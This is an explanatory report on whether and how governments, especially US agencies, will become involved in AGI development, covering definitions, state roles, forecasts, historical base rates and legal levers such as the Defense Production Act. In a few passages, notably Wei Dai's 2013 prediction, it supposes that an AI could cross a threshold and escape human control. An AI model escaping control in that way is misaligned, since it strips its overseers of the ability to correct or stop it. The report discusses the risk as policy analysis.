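# Government involvement in AGI development: the case for and against engaging state agencies early

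## What does it mean for a government to be involved in building AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Private companies, most of them American, lead the effort to build it. People working on AGI, or worried about it, disagree about how to deal with governments. Some would approach state agencies early, while those agencies still have no settled policies, programmes or controls for advanced AI. Others would leave the agencies alone. They disagree partly about whether governments will get involved whatever anyone does, and partly about whether earlier contact would make things go better or worse.

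When small groups first debated government involvement, AGI was a fringe research aim, and a single government grant could have funded a whole project. Today's frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, operate on a far larger scale. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. By June, Anthropic's latest valuation had passed $900 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, has $4.322 billion for all its work in the 2026 financial year.

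Although a valuation and a research budget measure different things, a ratio of about 200 to 1 suggests that no frontier developer needs a defence research grant to keep going. A developer is more likely to want a government contract, permission to release a model, or knowledge that only security agencies hold. Grants of the size that research agencies give could still decide what academic AI safety researchers work on.

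### Where AGI begins

"Nearly all the intellectual work people can do" is one definition among many, and sources differ on how capable a system must be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. Several concern work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another approach compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory; on that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Other definitions concern AI's effects. "Transformative AI", for example, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the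 Industrial Revolution did.

The choice of target greatly affects forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. The 69-year gap came from how the survey worded the target. AI has advanced so fast since the survey that neither date is a good guide now.

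The term "human-level" doesn't help much either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine and no agreed way to add up the results. So two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. This happened in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the dispute that followed was almost entirely about whether the model's behaviour counted as general intelligence, rather than about the behaviour itself. The same paper describes a scale from Google DeepMind that put frontier language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved a higher level for what most people had meant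 by AGI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI, arguing that her company's model Claude writes code about as well as its top engineers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which reports her view, adds that many definitions come from the companies themselves and tend to follow the features of each company's own product, which is a reason not to expect agreement soon.

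Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The RAND report also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it affects the economy or national security. Labour ministries can wait for the effects, but a security agency probably cannot, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous before anyone sells it, and may be dangerous well before it meets any definition of AGI. An agency can therefore get deeply involved with frontier developers without believing that AGI is near, or having any view about AGI.

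### Six roles for a state

A state agency is a body of government with its own staff, budget and mission, such as a research funder, an intelligence service or a testing institute. Agencies can take part in AI development in at least six roles, which run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Funder of research. The state pays and others do the work, as when DARPA supports teams in universities and companies.
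2. Customer. The state buys or uses the product. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about six of the company's engineers working inside the agency, according to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.
3. Tester. The state examines models, often before the public can use them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
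4. Regulator. The state sets binding conditions. The usual instrument is a general law such as the European Union's AI Act, but an agency can also bind a single firm: in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models, a step that lawyers describe as unprecedented in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
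5. Controller. Officials take particular decisions that the company would otherwise take. Later that month they chose a small group of American cybersecurity firms that could use Mythos 5, as reported by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.
6. Owner. The state holds shares in the developer or takes it over. The Chinese company DeepSeek took its first outside investment in May 2026, and the money came from the Chinese government, according to Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*.

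The order is only rough, because a role that sounds like deep involvement can carry little power. OpenAI has proposed giving the US government a 5% stake. Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses the idea as part of a fast-growing collection of state shareholdings. At OpenAI's March valuation, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or nearly ten times DARPA's 2026 annual budget. It would make the government an owner, but the government could not outvote the holders of the other 95%. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic involved no purchase of shares, but it cut off foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees.

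Small government stakes may matter more for the precedent they set than for their size. Tech Policy Press notes that Washington already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and that India's government may take a small one in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. The precedent is that when a state helps pay for AI, it acquires a claim on it. Full nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, is the most extreme form of state ownership. But a government can also gain considerable control without owning anything, through law, contracts, security rules and pressure, which some writers call soft nationalisation.

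### Which part of the government?

The government agencies that deal with AI have different jobs. Seven of them come up repeatedly in this debate.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, was founded in 1958 "to create and prevent technological surprise" for US national security. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds similarly risky research for the US intelligence agencies. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the official first point of contact for AI companies that want to work with the US government on testing. The US Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how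 to make them safer, while ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds high-risk research and is partly modeled on DARPA.

An agency's mission shapes what it wants from a developer. CAISI wants to measure what models can do. NIST reports that companies often give CAISI models with the safeguards weakened or removed for this purpose. CAISI has agreements for this work with five developers, which MeriTalk lists as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The NSA is a customer, and it has a use for the hacking skills that worry testers. DARPA is mostly interested in technology that does not work yet.

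These aims can conflict within one government. In early June 2026, several federal agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos model, but the White House, which had tried and failed to ban the company's products, offered them no guidance (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Two weeks later, White House limits cut off parts of the NSA from the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). That month, Anthropic was dealing with an agency that used its models, a department that restricted them, and a White House that hindered both the company and the agency.

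Even a single presidential order can involve many agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity that gives tasks to the Treasury, the NSA, the federal cyber defence agency and the White House budget office, among others. A proposal to "engage the government" is therefore vague unless it specifies an agency and what is wanted from it.

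### Three claims and three objections

Arguments about governments and AGI often conflate three claims. The first is that agencies will take an interest in AGI by assigning staff to it, spending money on it and asking for access to it. The second is that agencies will gain control, meaning the power to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying AGI. The third is that people outside government should invite agencies in early.

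Government interest in advanced AI is already clear, since each of the six roles has a 2026 example, but control requires much more. For eighteen days in June, the Commerce Department could decide which foreign nationals used two of Anthropic's models, and Sobhan reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. But an export licence does not determine what a company trains next, how fast it moves or how much it spends on safety. By the definition above, the department had strong influence over one kind of decision, which is well short of government control.

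The advice to talk to officials now does not follow from either prediction. Someone who gives that advice because they expect the state to eventually take over AGI must also assume that early talks will change what the state does when it takes over. Talks might change which agency leads, for instance, or what that agency knows about the risks. The advice can also be sound even if the state never takes control. A researcher who asks DARPA to fund work on AI safety need not believe that officials will ever run OpenAI.

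The simplest of three objections to early engagement is that government will get involved anyway, so inviting it changes nothing. The events of June 2026 lend this some support, because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without waiting for an invitation. But even if agencies are certain to take an interest, they might do so too late to learn much, or only after a crisis, in which case an earlier invitation would have been useful.

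A different objection is that involvement does not help, or does harm. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against central management and state ownership, and observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for far-reaching political control. His argument against control does not necessarily apply to a research grant or a safety test. Racing, in which competitors cut care or safety to be first, is a worry even with these lighter roles. The White House's AI page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and officials who think in those terms may treat a warning about AGI as a reason to hurry. This objection conflicts with the previous one, because an invitation that changes nothing cannot do harm.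 A critic has to choose between them or say which effects are fixed and which are not.

The remaining objection is that engagement could work, but people aim it at the wrong body. CAISI is the companies' official contact for testing, but under the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", which developers may choose to show the government before release. The test for that class is secret and concerns cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The voluntary testing framework was complete in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News'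 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A scientist worried that an AGI might escape human control could get a careful hearing at CAISI and still have no effect on the threshold, because the NSA sets it and it measures cyber capabilities.

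## Will governments take an interest in AGI whatever anyone does?

Some people who write about AGI expect governments to step in regardless of what anyone outside government does. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), made the case in a short 2024 post called *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. With the points that other writers have added, the argument has four premises:

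1. AGI would bring great military and economic power.
2. People outside the companies can see it coming.
3. Security officials watch for this kind of thing.
4. States have the means to make private companies comply.

The conclusion is that states will act before AGI is finished, or at least before it becomes too powerful for them to control. "Act" could mean anything from reading a company's progress reports to running the company, and much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

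### The case for each premise

The claim about power has the widest support. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an analysis of how the US government could control AI companies, assumes that advanced AI will have significant effects on national security and the global balance of power. An AGI could do research, including weapons research, faster than people can. If it could also improve itself, the first country to have one might stay ahead indefinitely. States tried to control nuclear weapons, missiles and strong cryptography once they understood what these technologies could do. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and the spread of missiles somewhat, but failed to contain cryptography. These precedents are good evidence that states will try to control AGI, but mixed evidence that they will succeed.

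AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and they sell their models to the public, so officials can follow much of the progress without special access. Policymakers also discussed AGI at a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025, held by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They considered which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous, and which precautions would be worth taking in any case (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk*, 2026).

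Herd thinks elected politicians could easily miss what AGI means until it is too late, because people are poor judges of matters outside their own expertise. But he doesn't believe the whole national security establishment could miss it, since tracking the balance of power is its job.

Herd points out that a government doesn't have to build AGI to control it, because governments have a monopoly on force. He writes that it takes only "a couple of guys with guns" who visit the company and say that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. He thinks existing security law would probably be enough, and that Congress would quickly pass new law if it were not.

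Herd's conclusion is more modest than the title of his post. He agrees that nationalisation and a new Manhattan Project are unlikely, and predicts "some measure of control". That could mean governments control well under half of the important decisions, which is this report's threshold for government control. He calls this outcome highly probable rather than certain.

He also admits that he kept quiet about government control for a while, in case others were staying silent to avoid alerting governments. That caution only makes sense if outsiders can affect whether governments notice, or at least how soon. So at least one believer in the argument did not at first act as though state interest were inevitable.

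### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a much more specific prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 and wrote that, one way or another, the US government would be in charge.

Aschenbrenner uses two analogies to explain how the government would get involved. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. Similarly, officials largely ignored the few physicists, such as Leo Szilard, who saw early that an atomic bomb was possible, but the government acted once most scientists came to share their view. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to follow the same pattern, with results accumulating until leading scientists,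 executives and officials agree that it is close. Along the way, he expects a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI companies might finally prompt the government to act.

The project he describes need not involve literal nationalisation. He compares it to the US military's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, with the developers merging more or less voluntarily and Congress providing trillions of dollars. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He says the question is "not if but when", and presents all this as what will happen whether or not people like it.

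The Covid analogy supports part of this, because it shows that a government can go from indifference to enormous effort within weeks. But the government was responding to a danger that was already killing people. The Covid response also shows that a government can do a great deal about a technology quickly without taking charge of the industry that makes it. Private companies developed the vaccines, and the government helped to pay for them and bought them.

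The forecast is also in tension with the claim that AGI is visible in advance. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that perhaps "a few hundred people in the world" realised what was about to happen. If he was right, outsiders could not yet see AGI coming in 2024, and the argument depended on them catching up in time. Many have done so since. Fortune reported that Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, said in June 2026 that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that discussion of nationalisation had mostly stayed within AI safety circles, classified discussions and scenario exercises until early 2026, when the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military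 uses of AI.

Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028, so his forecast could still come true. But the licence requirement that Anthropic faced in June 2026 shows that officials can respond to a model with unusual hacking skills by taking a much smaller step than he predicted.

### Does a state project follow from military importance?

The most direct reply to Aschenbrenner is that his reasoning would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Someone can make this objection while accepting nearly everything he says about the technology, including that investment in AI will grow enormously, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. Electricity was immensely powerful, spread quickly and became indispensable in war, since every tank and missile depends on it. Yet private inventors and firms developed it, and private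 firms still produce most of it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are similar. Governments need all of them to fight, but mostly buy them, often without being the largest customer.

A state can usually keep its advantage by guarding the last few steps of production. Anyone can generate electricity, and many firms can make jet engines, but nobody can build a B-2 bomber without particular blueprints and engineers. The government keeps those secret and leaves the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees much more of the chain.

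This objection applies only to the inference from the four premises to a state-run project, not to the premises themselves. It doesn't count against state interest, since it rests on the assumption that armed forces will be extremely interested in AI, buy a lot of it and build their own tools.

Whether the objection works depends on whether AGI turns out to be more like electricity, which needs equipment built around it to be useful, or more like a bomb, which is ready to use. Some evidence from 2024 supported the comparison with electricity. On SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself, while Devin, a coding product that surrounded a model with extra software, solved between 14% and 23%. If a model needs that much added to it, an intelligence agency can buy the model on the open market and keep only its own additions secret. But an AGI that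 could carry out any task on command would be a weapon for whoever held it, even with nothing added.

The comparison with electricity has a weakness, though. Small startups were building useful additions of this kind within months, so an adversary could too, and secrecy at that stage protects very little. Training is the hard part to copy because it needs advanced chips and a data centre that may cost $100 billion. But a thief who steals a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the benefit of that spending for almost nothing, which is not possible with an electricity industry. Advances in algorithms are also easy to steal because researchers carry them in their heads.

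The risk of theft gives security agencies a strong reason to get involved with frontier developers, whatever they think about AGI. It justifies guards, background checks and rules about who may see the weights. It is a much weaker reason to merge the companies under state direction, because a government can impose strict security on a contractor without taking over its business.

Scholars also disagree about what kind of military power AGI would bring. The introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the contributors differ on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. A government that expected AGI to change the nuclear balance would want to have it first. One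 that expected it mainly to spread destructive capabilities might care more about who else can use it, and could pursue that aim through export controls and testing without running its own project.

### Would officials notice, and could they act?

An early warning is useful only if it comes before it is too late to act, and some people doubt that it will. The first AI that alarms governments might also be the first that can do AI research by itself. Officials could then seize the leading developer and find that its rivals, with similar methods and enough chips, caught up within a year. The prospects are better if AI becomes able to do many long, ordinary jobs before it can improve AI. The effect on the economy would alert governments, and they might have years to bring the largest data centres under control before anything more dangerous existed. So the argument from visibility depends on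 the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them, and nobody can establish either in advance.

The evidence that officials will pay attention to AGI is mixed. Well after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, governments treated companies that announced plans to build AGI much like any other promising technology firm. They would have reacted differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. Officials may have taken the talk of AGI for marketing. Similarly, governments take SpaceX's rockets seriously but not its plans for Mars, and they worry that cryptocurrency will be used for tax evasion and illegal payments, not that it will replace national currencies. If that pattern holds for AGI, officials will respond to whatever AI can do now, such as breaking into computers, and discount what its makers say it will become.

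In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall argued that a cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington had left legislators unprepared for AGI, and that there might be only three years in which to act. This fits Herd's low opinion of politicians, but it is a problem for his argument, because security officials can't do everything without politicians. A large project needs money from Congress, and a significant new policy usually needs the president's support. Even alert officials can come close to losing. President Trump pulled the June 2026 order on voluntary model testing at the last minute, but his chief of staff, Treasury secretary and national cyber director revived it, as reported in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

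In the discussion under Herd's post, one reader questioned whether states still have the means to take over an AI company. The reader argued that politicians have to win elections, and technology companies decide what voters see online, where they spend much of their time. A company under threat could quietly promote bad news about a hostile politician, or learn of a planned takeover from officials' messages. Herd accepts that this might apply to Google and Meta, but replies that OpenAI and Anthropic don't control any media. He also thinks the government could use existing security law, so it wouldn't need a secret agreement between the parties. His reply seems right about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't explain how a government would deal with Google, which is both a frontier developer and the owner of the world's main search engine.

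### What people predicted in 2013

These disagreements about timing predate today's AI companies. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected opinions on whether the world's elites would handle AI well. He published them as *Elites and AI*, warning that they did not represent any particular group. Two of the opinions concern when governments would act.

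Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected plenty of warning before AI could compete broadly with people. In his main scenario, its arrival becomes fairly clear in advance, perhaps by years. Governments grow more concerned about safety and the effects on society, and serious work on both takes place in public and inside government. He was also fairly hopeful about the result. Each new problem in controlling AI should follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, so people get to practise. Poorly controlled AI is also less useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve control.

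The cryptographer Wei Dai was much more pessimistic. He thought that even if AI progressed steadily and efforts to control it seemed to be going well, some AI would probably eventually cross a threshold of intelligence and escape. Mainstream elites might then attempt a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and find methods of control that would work on more capable systems. He wasn't sure this would happen, and he expected it to come too late to matter if it did.

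Christiano and Dai could both accept that governments would eventually become concerned. They disagreed about how much time that would leave, because they disagreed about whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or at a threshold. Early, clumsy government efforts are useful practice if the danger grows gradually, but if there is a threshold, a government can spend years on existing problems and still be unready for the most important one, which arrives at the threshold.

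So far Christiano has been closer on timing. By 2026 several governments were funding, buying, testing or restricting frontier AI, while most people still thought of AGI as a future technology. He was less accurate about what would concern governments, at least in the United States, where the official threshold is about hacking rather than AI escaping human control. Dai's prediction remains untested, because it was about whether officials would get to the problem of AI escaping human control in time, and early interest in hacking doesn't show whether they will.

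The economist James Miller, whom *Elites and AI* also quotes, was pessimistic for nearly the opposite reason. He assumed that states would take an interest, and worried that the United States and China would each see the military value of superhuman AI and hurry to get it first, even if both knew that haste was dangerous.

### How often has the US government controlled important technologies?

Base rates, meaning how often something happened in comparable earlier cases, offer a rough check on all this. One estimate uses 27.5 technologies dating from 1886 to 2023. (The total isn't a whole number because some cases have less than full weight.) Each belongs to at least one of three groups: general-purpose technologies that came to affect the whole economy, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field aimed for and achieved, and technologies with both peaceful and military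 uses.

The estimate scores each case by whether the US government had control, again meaning control of at least half of the important decisions. Joint projects can count, but ordinary regulation doesn't. The government gets partial credit where several groups developed a technology under different arrangements. The electronic computer, for example, scores 0.33. The car and the laser score 0, and the first synthetic virus, made in 2002, scores 1.

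| Technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From wartime or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High-cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| All others | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

"Wartime" means the two world wars. A technology is high-cost if the developer who completed it spent a share of GDP that would come to more than a billion dollars today. Most of the others cost no more than the low hundreds of millions on this measure, the exception being ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, at about $675 million.

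AGI is likely to be expensive, since the hardware for GPT-4 alone cost an estimated $780 million and training has become far more costly since then. It therefore seems reasonable to give the high-cost cases more weight. If each one counts three times, the 3 controlled cases become 9 and the 8 high-cost cases become 24:

(9 + 4.7) / (24 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

The weight of three is a guess, but it doesn't affect the result much. Counting each high-cost case ten times would give about 35%, and no weight could take the result above 38%.

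A second calculation allows for relations with China. Suppose that a US–China cold war lasts for the next ten years, and that after this 70% of years are peaceful. During the first ten years the wartime rate of 35% applies. For the later period the rate is a mixture:

0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35% = 23.8%

The estimate took from Metaculus, a forecasting website, a 56% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years, and used it to weight the two periods:

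0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 23.8% ≈ 30%

If the next ten years are peaceful instead, and 80% of later years are too, the same method gives about 20%. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did then. That puts more weight on the first ten years, which moves the cold-war figure towards 35% and the peaceful one towards 19%.

The data don't show an obvious decline in US government control over time, which weakens the argument that older cases are a poor guide because the age of huge state projects is over. The American share of research spending has fallen, but perhaps less than people suppose. Among seven of the world's largest economies, it fell from about 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020, although the seven countries were not quite the same in both years.

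### How far to trust the 28%

The sample is tiny. If the 27.5 cases were a random draw from a larger set of technologies, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval would be about 15% to 47%. The comparisons between groups are even weaker. Only three of the eight high-cost technologies came under government control, and if one of them had not, the rate would be 25%, about the same as for cheaper technologies. With one fewer controlled case in wartime and one more in peacetime, both rates would be 28%.

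Those single cases matter because the judgements about control are debatable. The aeroplane scores 0 because the Wright brothers did not work for the government when they invented it. Yet during the Second World War the US government directed much of what Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman did. A critic of the data has also objected to a score of 0 for decoding the human genome, a project that the US government started and largely paid for. The defence is that the scores describe control at the moment of invention and should be about right on average. But the cases aren't consistent about which moment counts as the invention, and AI's score could depend on that choice. Academics worked out the first artificial neural networks in the mid-twentieth century with little government involvement, so under a strict rule AI might already count as a private invention.

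The list leaves out some obvious candidates, such as CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter, and mixes a field as broad as nanotechnology with very narrow results in virology. Adding or removing a few entries could easily change the rate.

The effect of war is also hard to separate from the effect of the period. The list has no cases from the years just after each world war, so the wartime and Cold War group contains every case from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, and the peacetime group contains every case before or after. War is a plausible reason for the difference, since many of the government's wartime technologies had a direct military purpose. But the pattern could also come from something else distinctive about the mid-twentieth century, such as how governments organised science, which a new cold war would not necessarily bring back.

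Even if this base rate were perfectly measured, it would be an imperfect test of Herd's argument. It measures who controlled a technology when it first worked, whereas Herd predicts that governments will take some control before superintelligence, which could come after the first AGI. The state did not control the aeroplane at its invention, for example, but directed it closely a few decades later. The chance that a government controls AGI at some stage should therefore be higher than the chance that it controls the first one. The rate is also too low as a guide to a technology that American companies are building, because it includes technologies from other countries, such as the car, that Washington could hardly have controlled.

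### What forecasters expect

A later exercise left out the foreign cases. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports on a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Bill Anderson-Samways had also compiled the cases behind the 28% figure. The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that makes the research of leading AI teams ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds the first one by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

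Their average answer was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. By type of project, the participants gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalising a company partway through the work, and 3% to legal compulsion. Aschenbrenner's joint venture resembles the consortium, which they considered the most likely type. Karp's prediction of nationalisation resembles one of the least likely, although a takeover after the model was finished would not have counted.

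The organisers showed the participants 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The share that came from government-led projects was 78% for very expensive projects, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies, and 23% for important AI systems. A simple statistical model that treats all five groups as equally relevant gives 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. AGI belongs in every group, and history does not show which one matters most. Someone who thinks of AGI as a megaproject will therefore reach a much higher estimate than someone who thinks of it as the next AI model, even if they agree on the historical facts.

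Most participants raised their estimates slightly when they saw these figures, and their first answers almost completely predicted their last ones. Anderson-Samways and Delaney take this as a sign that the uncertainty is real and hard to resolve by discussion. For comparison, they cite Metaculus users, who gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", a somewhat different target.

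Few of the reasons participants gave for not expecting a government-led project involve a government that doesn't care. Four people thought the government would prefer to support private companies, because it believes in markets or lacks the expertise. Four thought AI might advance too fast for a slow-moving government to set up a project in time. Three expected the government to acquire the system after a company had built it, once officials saw its strategic value. Only one suggested that the government might not find this particular capability striking enough. So the other 66% consists largely of futures in which the government is still involved, but as a customer or supporter of private companies, or only at a late stage.

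### Interest without control

Nearly everyone who argues against a state project still expects the state to be interested. The comparison with electricity assumes that militaries will be eager customers, and Dai is pessimistic because officials may get involved too late. These views and the official activity of 2026 strongly support the claim that agencies will take an interest in AGI whether or not anyone invites them. A researcher who avoids officials for fear of alerting them to AGI is probably trying to hide something officials already know about.

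The case that governments will take control is much weaker. Officials would also have to prefer directing the work to buying the results, persuade the president and Congress to agree, and act before the technology spreads. Estimates of the probability of a government-led project range from 13% to 34%, or up to 59% in a model that doesn't account for present-day politics, and none is close to certainty. The lighter kinds of control that Herd describes are more likely than such a project, but no one has carefully estimated how likely they are.

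Even if government interest in AGI is inevitable, that helps least in deciding when to engage officials. Aschenbrenner, who is as sure as anyone that the government will take over, thinks it matters a great deal whether officials understand the situation a couple of years before the crisis or only in the middle of it. The extra time would let them improve security and learn the subject before they had to make decisions about it. So on his account, people outside government could still make a difference by getting officials to understand sooner.

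## By what means can a state control a private AI developer?

Seth Herd thinks a couple of armed men at the door would be enough to bring an AI company under government control. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in their 2024 analysis of soft nationalisation, expect officials to use gentler tools. They argue that officials will add more of these tools, and so gain more control, as AI raises new security worries, until the line between regulation and nationalisation is unclear. They forecast this but do not recommend it.

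One paper lists thirteen groups of tools, or levers, that a state can use to control a private AI developer. They cover the company's management, products, customers, security and ownership. Most groups range from mild measures to severe ones. Oversight might begin with government access to data on how customers use a model and end with officials stationed permanently inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. Limits on development range from a duty to report large training runs, through a requirement for approval, to a ban.

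Cheng and Katzke expect government control to grow gradually, mainly because a full takeover would be expensive, unpopular and legally difficult. The industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding when they wrote, and the AI teams at companies like Google were closely tied to the rest of the business. American officials also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. So when a new danger appears, they expect officials to look for a combination of levers that can address it without government ownership. In one of their scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and Washington restricts where researchers can work. In another, a Chinese advance in autonomous weapons in 2029 leads to compulsory security clearances and government seats on company boards. The government buys a company outright only in the most extreme scenario, where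 a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups.

A reader objected that the term covers too much, because governments sign contracts with most industries and regulate them heavily, and nobody calls that nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke largely accepted this. A more serious problem is that they assume the government will respond to security concerns in a considered way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department suddenly imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's models, which ended after eighteen days. Their account of the range of levers has held up better than their view that control would grow step by step.

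### The legal levers

The simplest way for a government to control a developer is to choose what it buys and on what terms. No company has a right to a government contract, so an agency that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy elsewhere. A procurement ban is more severe, because it can also stop other contractors from using the supplier's products in government work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, explains one such power. Under a 2010 law, now section 3252 of Title 10, the Secretary of Defense can exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law doesn't let the Secretary bar a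 company from supplying other agencies, or order defence contractors to stop all business with it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 provides a similar power, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President require a firm to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Other parts of the Act let the government pay for new production and demand information from industry. These powers are meant for "national defense", but the Mercatus Center notes that the legal definition includes homeland security, space and emergency preparedness. Presidents of both parties have made use of this breadth, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the law a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* also stresses that the Act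 does much more than commandeer goods, and says that its application to AI could be substantial. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests, as Boak (2024) describes in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

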